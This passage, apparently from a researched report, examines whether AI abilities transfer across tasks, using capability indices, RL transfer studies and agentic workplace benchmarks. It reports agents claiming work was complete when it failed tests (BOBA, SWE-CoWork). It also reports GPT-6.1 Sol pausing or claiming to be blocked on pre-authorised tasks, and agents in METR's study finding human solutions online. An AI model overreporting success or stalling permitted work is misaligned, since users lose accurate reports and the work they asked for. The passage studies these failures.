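1 / (1 + e^(−a × (c − d))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50% on it. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index came out, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A mathematics test therefore predicts how models will rank on a programming test almost as well as another programming test does.

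In Epoch AI's data, the second component, which captures variation that the main component leaves out, gave positive weights to tests of computer use and office work, and negative weights to tests of video understanding and very hard mathematics. Among models of equal general capability, those better at agent tasks therefore tended to be worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Claude models scored highest on this component, hence the "Claudiness" of the title. The component was only borderline significant, but a later Epoch AI analysis, *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), found a similar imbalance. Claude models did better at software than their general index predicted and worse at mathematics, although the gap in mathematics had shrunk to within a point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

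### Why newer models are better at everything

In the small table above, mathematics and software scores correlate at 0.6, but within each year the model with the higher mathematics score has the lower software score. The positive correlation comes entirely from the difference between 2025 and 2026, which separate training in each subject could have produced.

Developers train models for many things at once. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain cite a report in The Information that in 2025 Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on reinforcement learning environments. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, and developers pay to improve each of them because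 customers want them all.

A model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in Zhu's main factor, which resembles the main component but uses only the variance that the benchmarks share. Zhu tried to remove the effect of time by subtracting each benchmark's trend over time and repeating the analysis with three factors. The main factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, compared with 33% if the three factors had equal shares. The size of this drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall.

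A dominant factor remained after the adjustment, but this does not show that one ability produces another. Two models released in the same month may differ greatly in size and in how much their developers spent on them, and the more expensive one is likely to be better at most things.

Zhu's results give some evidence that reasoning and long-horizon autonomy rise together. Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid professional work or require many tool calls. A model's average on the other eleven benchmarks predicted 77% of the variation in its score on one of these four, while release timing and scale alone predicted 46%. The eleven included the other three work-related benchmarks, which makes the prediction easier. Zhu left the only benchmark with images out of the main comparison because too few models had taken it, so the analysis provides no evidence about visual perception.

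Strong correlations between popular benchmarks may also fail to extend to other tasks. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) gave 23 open models four well-known tests of common sense, such as choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. They then tested the models on eight tasks that should need common sense, including recognising sarcasm, understanding indirect requests and working out what a character wrongly believes.

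The commonsense scores were consistently useful for predicting only a few of these tasks, mainly the one about false beliefs and one about physically impossible stories. On average, a model's rank on a commonsense benchmark differed by six positions from its rank on one of the eight tasks, compared with about 7.7 if the 23 models were ranked at random. Benchmarks of social common sense did not predict social tasks reliably better than other benchmarks did. After controlling for size, model family, and knowledge of grammar and academic subjects, Gevers and Daelemans found no statistically significant correlation. With only 23 models, they could easily have missed a moderate one, and some of the tasks had fewer than 100 questions. The models were also fairly old and had at most 72 billion parameters. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a benchmark measures the general ability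 it is named after.

### Separating the problems from the reward

Training experiments give more direct evidence of transfer. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) separated two choices that usually go together, which prompts a model is trained on and how it is rewarded. In each run, they trained the base model Qwen3-4B-Base with the same reinforcement learning algorithm on 5,000 prompts, which were either competition mathematics, questions from many academic subjects, or ordinary chat requests.

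For mathematics and academic questions, the reward could come either from checking the final answer or from a reward model, a separate network trained on human preferences that scores the whole response without seeing a correct answer. The table shows the results in percent. AlpacaEval tests open-ended conversation by measuring how often another language model prefers the model's answer to a reference answer, after a correction for length.

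| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Checked answer | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Academic subjects | Checked answer | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Academic subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
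| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on chat improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, except on the hard AIME problems. But training on mathematics left the model far worse at conversation than training on chat did, and changing the reward made little difference as long as the prompts were mathematical. Conversation improved most when the prompts were open-ended and the reward covered the whole response. Answers to a competition problem presumably differ in little except correctness, so the model can learn little else from them, even when a reward model scores them.

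These effects are large, but some of them may not be transfer. Five quite different kinds of training each raised the programming score by 20 to 26 points, although the mathematical and academic prompts contained almost no programming. The model could probably already write these programs after pretraining, and reinforcement learning of any of these kinds made it do so more reliably. The speed of the gains is also consistent with this. After training on only 1,000 chat prompts, the model had reached its final level in programming and made more than half of its gain in mathematics, while it kept improving in conversation up to 5,000 prompts.

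Better formatting explains little of the gain in mathematics. Yin and colleagues found that only 1.8% of the original model's responses on MATH500 had correct reasoning but a badly formatted answer, while reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20% after training. But training the model to imitate 5,000 chat conversations lowered its MATH500 score to 46.2%.

The advantage in conversation may partly reflect what the test measures. A reward model predicts which answers people prefer, and the judge in AlpacaEval makes nearly the same assessment. With a different judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the score for chat training fell from 61.2% to 21.9% and the other score from 29.9% to 8.9%, so chat training was still well ahead. Replying well to a single request is also a much smaller achievement than completing an open-ended project. Yin and colleagues found the same pattern with an eight-billion-parameter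 model, but every test used a single response, without extended reasoning or tools.

The order of training also made a difference. Training the model on mathematics after chat lowered its AlpacaEval score from 61.2% to 52.2%, so a later stage of training can weaken an ability that an earlier stage brought out. Training it on chat after mathematics gave 83.2% on MATH500, higher than either kind of training alone, but only 48.8% on AlpacaEval. Mixing the two kinds of prompt under one reward model gave 78.6% on MATH500 and 54.0% on AlpacaEval.

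### Practice at repairing software

In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested whether training for long software tasks improves programming in general. They used seven public models that other developers had tuned for SWE-bench, a benchmark in which an agent receives a description of a fault in a real software project and has to repair it. Almost half of the tasks in its widely used "Verified" version come from one project, the web framework Django.

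Shibaev and colleagues built three new tests from Django itself: writing a missing method (a short unit of a program), completing a half-written one, and finding and repairing a damaged one. They also used LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming puzzles. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost compared with the model it was built from.

| Tuned model | SWE-bench | Writing | Completing | Repairing | LiveCodeBench |
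|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

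Outside SWE-bench, scores fell in 18 of 28 comparisons and rose in 10. Six of the ten gains were in writing methods. The largest declines exaggerate the loss of programming skill because they came from two models, OpenHands LM 32B and SWE-agent-LM-7B, that sometimes ignored the required format. With about 350 problems per test and one attempt at each, changes of two or three points may be due to chance. If declines and gains were equally likely, 28 comparisons would still produce at least 18 declines about 9% of the time. Shibaev and colleagues therefore interpret the results as showing no general improvement and occasional harm.

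Their own training runs gave a similar result. They trained three copies of each of two Qwen models, one copy for each of the three Django tasks. All six copies improved at their training task, but scores on the other tests rose in 5 cases and fell in 13. Training the smaller model on repair, for example, raised its repair score from 17.8% to 41.0% and changed its other three scores by less than three points.

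These results are good evidence against the idea that programming is a single skill that improves with any programming practice. They are weaker evidence about agents, because the models in the Django tests had no tools and had to answer in one response. An agent tuned for SWE-bench may have learned to search through a project, run its tests and react to the results, but it could not use those skills in the Django tests.

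### Practice at using tools

In two experiments, Surge AI tested agents on other agent tasks and found more transfer. The company sells training environments of the kind it tested, so it has a commercial interest in finding that they teach general skills.

In the first experiment, *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) simulated a retailer of computer parts with more than 2,500 records, including customers, orders and products. An agent answered customers' requests using 23 tools. In one task, it had to find which parts of a planned computer were incompatible, recommend a replacement and work out the new price. Experts wrote criteria for each task. A language model judged which criteria the agent had met, and the agent's reward was the share it met.

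Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, once through 1,000 tasks. On 150 tasks it had not practised, the share on which it met every criterion rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. It also improved on outside benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL Simple (one function call) | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| BFCL Parallel (several calls at once) | 91.0% | 95.5% |
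| τ²-Bench Retail (customer service) | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon (long tasks across many programs) | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The gain on τ²-Bench Retail is the least surprising, since it is also customer service for a shop. Toolathlon is a better test of transfer because its tasks include marking students' assignments and managing servers. Over three runs, the share of Toolathlon tasks that the model completed at least once rose from 29.6% to 35.2%, and the share it completed every time rose from 9.3% to 17.6%. Of the tasks it completed at least once, it completed about a third every time before training and half afterwards. Much of the improvement was therefore in consistency, which matters especially in long tasks.

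Mehta and colleagues trained one model and did not compare it with a copy trained on something else for the same amount of time. Their explanation, that realistic and varied tasks teach general working habits, is plausible but untested. Any practice at calling tools might have had the same effect.

In the second experiment, Surge AI trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on office work in 27 categories, such as spreadsheets, calendars and file systems. A typical task took 25 to 40 or more rounds of tool calls. The model first learned by imitating examples, then by reinforcement learning. Its score rose by 17.3 percentage points on similar tasks held back from training, 9.6 on Toolathlon, 5.3 on τ²-Bench and 3.5 on a newer version of BFCL. The training collection is called "Enterprise Agents: Toolathlon". Surge AI says it shares no tasks with the Toolathlon benchmark, but the name suggests a similar design,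 so the 9.6-point gain may overstate how well the skills transfer.

The gain in software engineering is stronger evidence of transfer. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Agentic RL* (2026), a blog post about the technical paper on the experiment, reports that the model improved by 5.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of long software repairs, and by 2.8 on Terminal-Bench 2. Its training included no software engineering tasks, but some of the office tasks involved typing commands in a terminal, so the model had practised part of what a software agent does.

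Judging from records of the runs, the model seems to have carried general working habits over to new tasks. In one held-out task, it had to compare four reports with a library's catalogue and save a list of changes to a file. Before reinforcement learning, it collected the right evidence but never wrote the file. Afterwards, it recovered from opening the wrong sheet, wrote the file and checked its contents. It also began to make several independent tool calls at once, which saves space in its context. The reward did not include either habit, but both help the model finish tasks and are as useful in software projects as in office work.

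### Does more reasoning make a better agent?

Another way to test for a link between abilities is to let the same agent reason more and see whether it completes more tasks. This measures the effect of computation per answer. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks covering software, science, web browsing and customer service. For four models, they compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark.

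Accuracy was equal or lower with more reasoning in 21 of the 36 combinations. The paper's abstract describes this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but the 21 include ties. If extra effort made no difference, accuracy would rise in about half of the combinations and fall in the rest, so the result is closer to showing no consistent benefit than to showing harm. The four models date from 2025, and the higher setting for Claude allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning.

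The reasons for failure help explain why more reasoning helped so little. Kapoor, Stroebl and their colleagues used a language model to examine the records of 1,634 runs on three of the benchmarks. In about 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file, and more reasoning cannot restore a missing file. On two of the benchmarks, more than 60% of the failures involved breaking an explicit instruction in the final answer, and more reasoning might prevent some of these.

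Checking results was more clearly correlated with success. Agents that took steps to verify their work, such as writing a test, were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Easy tasks may also be easier to check, so this doesn't prove that checking caused the success.

Newer models seem to benefit more from extra effort. In Mehta and colleagues' simulated retailer, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 22.1% of the tasks at its standard setting, 26.2% at high effort and 30.8% at maximum effort with adaptive thinking, where the model decides how much to reason. GPT-5.5's official Toolathlon score, at very high effort, is also higher than Surge AI's score for it at medium effort, though the testers differed. Developers have since trained models to reason between tool calls, which may be why extra effort now helps more. These comparisons are too few to establish a general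 rule, but they are enough to reject the older result as a description of current agents.

### What could reconcile the results

In these experiments, skills seem to transfer more between tasks that share a procedure than between tasks that share a subject. Models tuned to repair Django as agents did not become generally better at writing Django code in a single response. A model trained on office work did become better at repairing software, which involves the same procedure of gathering information, acting through tools, checking the result and finishing. This would also explain why Cheng and colleagues found that mathematics practice helped some skills and damaged others, such as stopping at the right time after a tool call.

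The breadth of training probably matters too. A model that practises one kind of task in one harness can raise its reward by learning the peculiarities of that harness. Learning the peculiarities of 27 kinds of task is harder, so habits that work in all of them become relatively more useful. Yang and colleagues' small models did best after practising a mixture of subjects, which is consistent with this. None of the agent experiments varied breadth alone.

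The models also differ in how they were trained. Most of those tuned for SWE-bench learned from recorded runs. DeepSWE-Preview learned through reinforcement learning and was the only one with more gains than losses elsewhere, but it also started from a different model, so this single case is weak evidence. A larger comparison, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 models tuned for reasoning and found that most did not carry their gains in mathematics over to other subjects. Those trained with reinforcement learning did better than those trained on example solutions. The paper's controlled experiments suggest that the main cause is where the examples come from, because models kept more of their other abilities when they learned from their own attempts. Such attempts are already likely under the model's current weights, so learning from them should require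 smaller changes.

None of these experiments measured visual perception before and after training, so they cannot show whether practice at reasoning or office work would have helped Luna recognise the electrical cover.

Model size does not fully explain the difference in results. The successful agent experiments used models with 122 and 357 billion parameters, while the models tuned for SWE-bench had 7 or 32 billion. But the 7 and 32 billion parameter R2EGym models gained and lost on the same tests, and Yin and colleagues found broad gains with only four billion parameters.

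Size may matter mainly because it determines how much a model can learn from practice. When the reward required complete success, Surge AI's model earned one on 16.8% of tasks in four attempts before its training on office work. A smaller version, with 35 billion parameters, earned one on 2.4%. Giving credit for each criterion met raised the larger model's share to 82.7%. A stronger pretrained model succeeds occasionally at more kinds of task, which gives reinforcement learning more successes to reinforce in each. Scaling pretraining could therefore raise several abilities together even if practice in one didn't improve the others.

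## Tests that give agents a whole project

In most of the tests described so far, an agent gets one task with clear instructions and starts afresh on the next. Office work is rarely like this. An accountant closing a company's books may rely on figures she produced last week, learn halfway through that one was wrong, and have to notice by herself that nobody has filed a tax form. In 2026, researchers built several tests that resemble such work more closely.

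These tests differ from ordinary benchmarks in up to four ways. Later stages use what the agent produced in earlier ones, so an error can spread. Conditions change while the agent is working, for example when a client sends a correction. The agent has to infer some of its duties from emails or a company handbook. In many of the tests, a project counts as a success only if the agent has done everything required.

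All-or-nothing scoring makes small differences in reliability look large, as it does when every token of an answer has to be right. It suits work in which one mistake makes the rest useless, such as a contract with the wrong payment date. It is less fair when an agent books the right flights and hotel but leaves out a restaurant.

### A refinancing project, step by step

*DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds 11 professional projects from real materials, with the help of 13 experts. In one project, Project Mars, the agent works for a team that is arranging new loans for a digital infrastructure business. The project has 13 subtasks. The agent has up to four hours for each and keeps its files from one subtask to the next.

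The first four subtasks are due diligence, the investigation that comes before a deal. The agent reports on the company's earnings and the cash it has to pay its debts, its environmental permits and insurance, the condition of its assets, and its taxes. It then turns the four reports into a presentation for lenders and a briefing for the investment committee. If the agent finds that a permit is still outstanding, for example, both documents need to take account of it.

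At the seventh subtask, the agent receives a notice of new rates and feedback from lenders. It revises the loan terms, builds a financial model from them, adds scenarios, and uses the results in documents for the committee and the lenders. A simulated reviewer reads what the agent sent and asks questions about it, so two agents may face different questions. Finally, the agent assembles six files for the signing. The amounts, assumptions and open conditions must agree across the files, and the permit must be listed among those conditions if it is still unresolved.

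The agent needs reasoning to work out whether the company could still pay its debts on the new terms. It needs grounding because similar figures can refer to different things. For example, it could mistakenly enter a group's total borrowing as the balance of a single loan. It needs long-horizon autonomy to keep track of the permit from the second subtask to the thirteenth. If it leaves an old rate in the financial model at the eighth subtask, the scenarios, the committee's documents and the signing files may be consistent with one another but wrong.

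### The same subtask, alone and inside a project

*HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) collects 32 everyday projects from people with varied backgrounds and recreates them in a simulated world with 70 web applications. Projects can take thousands of steps and have an average of 195 scoring criteria each. The best model fully completed 31.5% of the subtasks with a minimal harness and 38.5% with a fuller one. No model completed a whole project with either harness.

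The result of zero out of 32 projects adds little information to the 38.5% subtask completion rate. A model that completes each subtask with a probability of 0.385 would finish a project of five independent subtasks 0.8% of the time, so it would have a 76% chance of finishing none of the 32. With ten subtasks per project, it would finish about one project in 14,000.

Chua's result of zero means that the model failed at least one subtask in every project. If it had instead completed 38.5% of subtasks by doing some projects perfectly and failing at the others, a user could have learned which projects to hand over.

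A more informative experiment gave agents some of the subtasks in isolation. Chua found that agents did substantially worse on these subtasks inside the complete projects, even when judged by the same criteria. Since the requirements are the same in both conditions, the surrounding project must cause the drop. Zhao's arithmetic chains had the same design and showed the same kind of drop.

Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten coding agents on 280 chains of 20 requests, in which each request built on the one before. On average, the agents completed 95% of requests given one at a time and 51% of requests in chains.

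Gupta attributes the drop to mistakes the agents missed. An agent declared a request done when its own tests passed, even if those tests did not catch an error. After such an error, the next request failed about twice as often. Doubling a failure rate of 5% gives only 10%, so most of the drop probably comes from undetected mistakes accumulating in the same code. When Gupta asked agents whether a piece of code was correct, they were right 53% of the time, about the same as guessing.

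In the earlier formula for recovery, these agents have a low error rate e but also a low repair rate c. Telling them that a request had failed and giving them one chance to repair it raised c. They then completed 59% of the chained requests, and a repaired mistake no longer harmed later requests.

Workload may matter as well as dependence. Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work* reports that completion rates fell from 16.7% to 8.7% across three agent systems as the number of simultaneous tasks rose from 12 to 46. Those systems completed few tasks even with the lighter load, so the figures may not apply to current agents.

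### Why ORGWorld gives a brighter picture

*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026), published in the same week as HandsOffBench, reported much higher scores. Agents had to work a nine-hour day in one of 56 simulated companies, with nine business systems, a company handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. Each day combined routine duties with a cross-department project, parts of which only colleagues could complete. New events arrived during the day, and the agent had to decide what to put off. A day counted as solved only if the agent met every responsibility and did nothing prohibited.

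Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%. The two tests are strict in similar ways but differ in many other ways.

| | HandsOffBench | ORGWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | Everyday project | Nine-hour workday |
| Number of units | 32 | 56 |
| How the parts connect | Later stages use earlier decisions, values and files | Routine duties alongside one project with dependent steps |
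| What the test checks | Final state and quality of the files, with 195 criteria on average | Business outcomes, prohibited actions and timing |
| Whole units completed by the best model | None | 69.6% |

Without its two leading models, ORGWorld would have looked like another test that agents mostly fail. Small differences in accuracy on each duty can produce large gaps in the share of days solved. If a workday consists of 20 independent duties, a model that gets each one right 98.2% of the time would solve 69.6% of the days, while one that gets each right 92.3% of the time would solve 20%. That difference of about six points per duty is enough to separate Fable 5.2 from the 13 weakest models.

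How much the parts of a task depend on each other probably matters too. An ORGWorld agent that mishandles a routine duty in the morning has failed the day, but it may still do the afternoon's duties correctly. In a HandsOffBench project, a wrong value in an early stage can cause errors in the later stages that use it. The handbook also gives ORGWorld's agents written procedures for much of the work, so the days are less open-ended than they sound.

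Having more criteria lowers scores in two ways. An agent would have to meet each of 195 independent criteria 99.6% of the time to complete half of the projects in HandsOffBench. Some criteria may also be wrong. If one in a hundred were, 86% of projects would include at least one faulty criterion, and even a perfect agent could not complete them. Wong used expert review and checked that the workdays in ORGWorld were solvable, which makes failures there easier to attribute to the agents.

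Despite its high score in ORGWorld, Fable 5.2 would get through a five-day week without a failed day only 16% of the time if it succeeded each day at its average rate, independently of the other days.

### Finding the work

An agent has to recognise an unstated duty before it can carry it out. Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *AutoBuddy*, measured the two steps separately. They simulated six months in the life of a company and gave an agent one employee's emails, chats, calendar, files and business records as they stood on a particular day. The agent first had to list the tasks the employee still owed. It then carried out each task that it had correctly identified, in a fresh session, and a program compared its changes with the right outcome. Chen and colleagues ran 17 models three times on the same 120 tasks. These are the results for five of them:

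| Model | Tasks found | Average score on tasks found | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.7% | 73.9% | 69.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.0% | 67.6% | 65.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.9% | 54.8% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.1% | 58.2% | 47.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.3% | 47.1% | 23.4% |

The overall score is roughly the product of the other two scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost most of its credit by overlooking tasks. Opus 5.5 overlooked so few that finding them all would raise its score only to about 74%, if its work on those tasks were as good as its work on the rest.

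In one task, an agent failed because it lost a detail between finding the work and doing it. In a chat, someone asked an employee which jobs in an experiment had failed and why, and mentioned that nothing had arrived by email yet. Opus 5.5 looked through five computing jobs, found that one had run out of memory and another had exceeded its time limit, and emailed the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol found the same failures and causes, but it had left out "by email" when it wrote down the task, so it replied in the chat. It scored zero, although its reasoning was right and a real colleague might well have been satisfied.

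The GPT-6 models instead lost credit for pausing, because the simulation had authorised all changes in advance. GPT-6.1 Sol stopped to ask a question or reported that it was blocked in 41% of the tasks it carried out, compared with 7.3% for Opus 5.5.

Some of the questions were sensible. In one case, someone emailed an employee to ask that every unsent invoice of 1,500 or more go out, whatever its due date. The same day, that person also asked in a chat message for those already overdue to go out. GPT-6 Luna took these as conflicting rules, asked which one applied and sent nothing. Chen and colleagues had intended two separate tasks, but many managers would want an agent to check before sending invoices to customers. Other questions were unnecessary. GPT-6.1 Sol asked for more material every time it had to summarise a certain list of risks, while Opus 5.5 completed those tasks in all nine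 attempts.

The overall score also does not count needless work against an agent. Grok 4.7 came fourth, although it treated 88% of the finished items on its lists as still open. This mistake did not lower its score because agents carried out only the listed tasks that matched real ones. In a real office, it might have answered dozens of old requests a second time.

Chen and colleagues conclude that finding work and doing it are distinct abilities, partly because the accuracy of a model's task list barely predicted how well it carried tasks out (r = 0.27). But the share of real tasks a model found was a better predictor (r = 0.65, or 0.50 without the three models that were worst at finding tasks). These correlations are rough because they come from only 17 models. They are compatible with two abilities that generally rise together, with exceptions such as GPT-6.1 Sol.

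On larger assignments, agents may have to ask other people what needs to be done. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) placed coding agents in a simulated engineering organisation where 26 colleagues each knew part of what the software had to do. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right person but learned only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held, partly because agents did not ask again when a colleague put off a question. The two best models passed about 63% of the tests for the required changes but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

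Xuan then gave two models all the requirements at the start. They passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests but completed no more assignments, so asking better questions alone would not have been enough to complete more of them. In the main experiment, 31% of the requirements that agents reported as complete failed their tests.

### Keeping the parts consistent

Liu and colleagues scored each subtask in their projects when the agent submitted it and then scored the final package. Claude Opus 5, the best of seven systems, averaged 79.8 out of 100 on subtasks and 65.0 on final packages. The other six also scored lower on the final packages, and the drops ranged from 11.3 to 18.5 points. In an investigation of a manufacturing group's finances, Opus 5 averaged 88.4 on the subtasks but scored 54.6 on the final package.

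Liu and colleagues interpret the drop as a failure to keep the work coherent as it evolves. The scores are only moderate evidence for this, because the final score includes just 1,150 of the 3,828 subtask criteria, which may be harder than the rest, and adds 485 about agreement between files and the package as a whole. Agents also scored lower on the quality of individual files, where the systems' averages ranged from 38.1 to 65.7, than on consistency across files, where they ranged from 50.9 to 73.0. Some of the low marks for files do reflect poor updating, however, since a final file should contain every later revision.

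The individual cases are better evidence. In the same financial investigation, new feedback lowered a planned payment from 48.4 million yuan to 42.5 million. The agent running on GLM 5.2 put the right amount in its change note but left the old one in the table that fed its calculations. The agent in the online shop made a similar error when it reported a repair after changing a file the shop never loaded.

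An audit project provides a rough measure of how often this happens. All seven systems directly addressed the reviewers' comments. Four passed a check on whether they had carried the consequences into the other affected files, and only one passed a check on whether a reader could trace those consequences from file to file. Understanding a correction was therefore easier than applying it. To apply a correction, an agent has to know which of its earlier files depend on it, and the new message doesn't list them.

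In a long project, an agent can also repair earlier failures if it treats the subtasks as connected. In an investigation of suspicious payments, Claude Opus 5 scored zero on the second subtask because it never submitted the required workbook. During the third subtask it noticed that the workbook was missing, rebuilt it with 3,327 transactions and finished with a score of 84.1, the highest of the seven.

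A language model did the scoring, and Liu and colleagues checked it against experts on three of GPT-5.6 Sol's packages. The model and the experts agreed on 93% of 478 decisions. That is good enough to compare averages, but small differences between systems may mean little. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 1.3 points lower than Opus 5 overall and took about two hours per project, compared with ten and a half for Opus 5.

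### How fast the scores are rising

Scores on professional work have risen quickly, though mostly on tests that are easier than a whole project. *APEX-Agents* (2026) gives agents 480 tasks written by investment bankers, consultants and lawyers, along with the software and files a person would use. The Remote Labor Index counts the projects on which human evaluators judge an agent's work to be at least as good as a paid professional's.

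Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) made *Agents' Last Exam* from work that experts had already done, often over days or weeks. It has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields and excludes occupations whose main work is physical. An agent may have to use specialised design software as well as write code, and a program scores the result. One task is to rebuild a computer game so that its maps and characters match the original.

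| Test | Best result at first | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | 24.0% (Gemini 3 Flash, January 2026) | 75.5% (Claude Sonnet 5.5, version 1.1) |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Below 50% on the easiest tier and below 10% on the hardest (GPT-5.5, June 2026) | 47.5% overall (GPT-6.2 Astra, version 1.1) |

The later figures come from Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and a leaderboard published by Snorkel AI. Two of the tests have changed version, so their gains are approximate. For Agents' Last Exam, we can say only that the leading model now scores slightly higher on the whole test than the best model in June did on the easiest part.

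The Remote Labor Index shows the clearest sequence of gains. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 4.17%, Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Fable 5 scored 15.8%, so the score roughly doubled twice. According to the Center for AI Safety, the newer models also had stronger harnesses, so the gains did not come from the models alone. Harnesses can make a large difference. On Snorkel AI's list, OpenAI's Astra built 15.8% of a set of financial models correctly in OpenAI's Codex harness and 7.9% in ChatGPT.

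Models can score low on a test and still be improving quickly at it. Scores rose by 51 percentage points on APEX-Agents and by 13 on the Remote Labor Index, but percentages move slowly near zero. The odds of success rose about tenfold on the first and about sevenfold on the second. The periods and harnesses differ, so the comparison is loose. Still, the results fit a growing gap no better than they fit Todd's view that people mistake being worse at something for improving slowly at it.

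According to Liu and colleagues' comparison of test designs, APEX-Agents and GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, both set single professional tasks. Neither introduces new information during a task or sets later tasks that build on the agent's earlier files. A high score on either is good evidence that an agent can produce a sound financial analysis from a fixed set of documents, but much weaker evidence that it would notice, two weeks later, that a new document had made the analysis wrong. Employers may also want more than these tests measure. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

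### Choosing what to investigate

The client decides the purpose of a refinancing or an audit, but in open-ended research the investigator also has to choose which questions to pursue. This choice matters because even a competent answer to the wrong question has little value.

The research in these tests is limited in scope. One of Liu and colleagues' projects, on stock-index futures, sets the question and six subtasks in advance. The agent checks the data, proposes and tests factors that might guide trading, settles on a plan for its model and simulates the trades. It may recommend not trading if the evidence supports this, so it doesn't need to invent a discovery.

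Chen and colleagues set 120 tasks, four of which require the agent to choose which of several AI training runs a laboratory should take forward. In their example, the run with the lowest loss is the wrong choice because it used more data, and the laboratory compares only runs trained on the same data. Wrong or incomplete content, which included choosing the wrong run, was the main failure on research tasks, at 27.8%. The agent has to judge evidence in these tasks, but again somebody else has chosen the question.

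In much research, deciding how to measure success is part of the work. Claude Mythos 5 chose its measures poorly on METR's open-ended research task, but one task is little evidence about models in general.

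## From a passed test to usable work

People who grade agents also have to choose a measure of success. A program can check only what somebody wrote a test for, and whoever uses the work may care about other things too. In the online shop, the agent's repair might stop the double charges and pass every test. The programmer responsible for the code could still reject it because the agent copied the payment function instead of changing it, which would force her to make every later change twice. Even if she accepts the repair, it saves her time only if checking it was quicker than doing it herself.

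### Code that works but isn't ready

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) compared the two standards on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own programmers 1.3 hours on average. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them, and METR graded its code with the original programmers' tests, which the agent never saw. The agent passed 38% of the time, with a 95% interval of 19 points either way. METR left out several runs in which the agent had found the human solution online.

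METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's patches, or proposed changes to the code, and judged that the project could adopt none of them without substantial extra work. Four had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, three broke rules on formatting or similar matters, and one didn't do its main job correctly. Poor documentation and formatting were about as common among the patches that failed the tests, so passing was little evidence that the rest of the work was good.

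Four patches is a very small sample. Even if half of all patches that pass were usable, all four would be unusable 6% of the time. Both projects also have stricter standards than most software projects, and the reviewers were not the people who run these two.

For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. They came from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified and reviewed 296 patches written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch.

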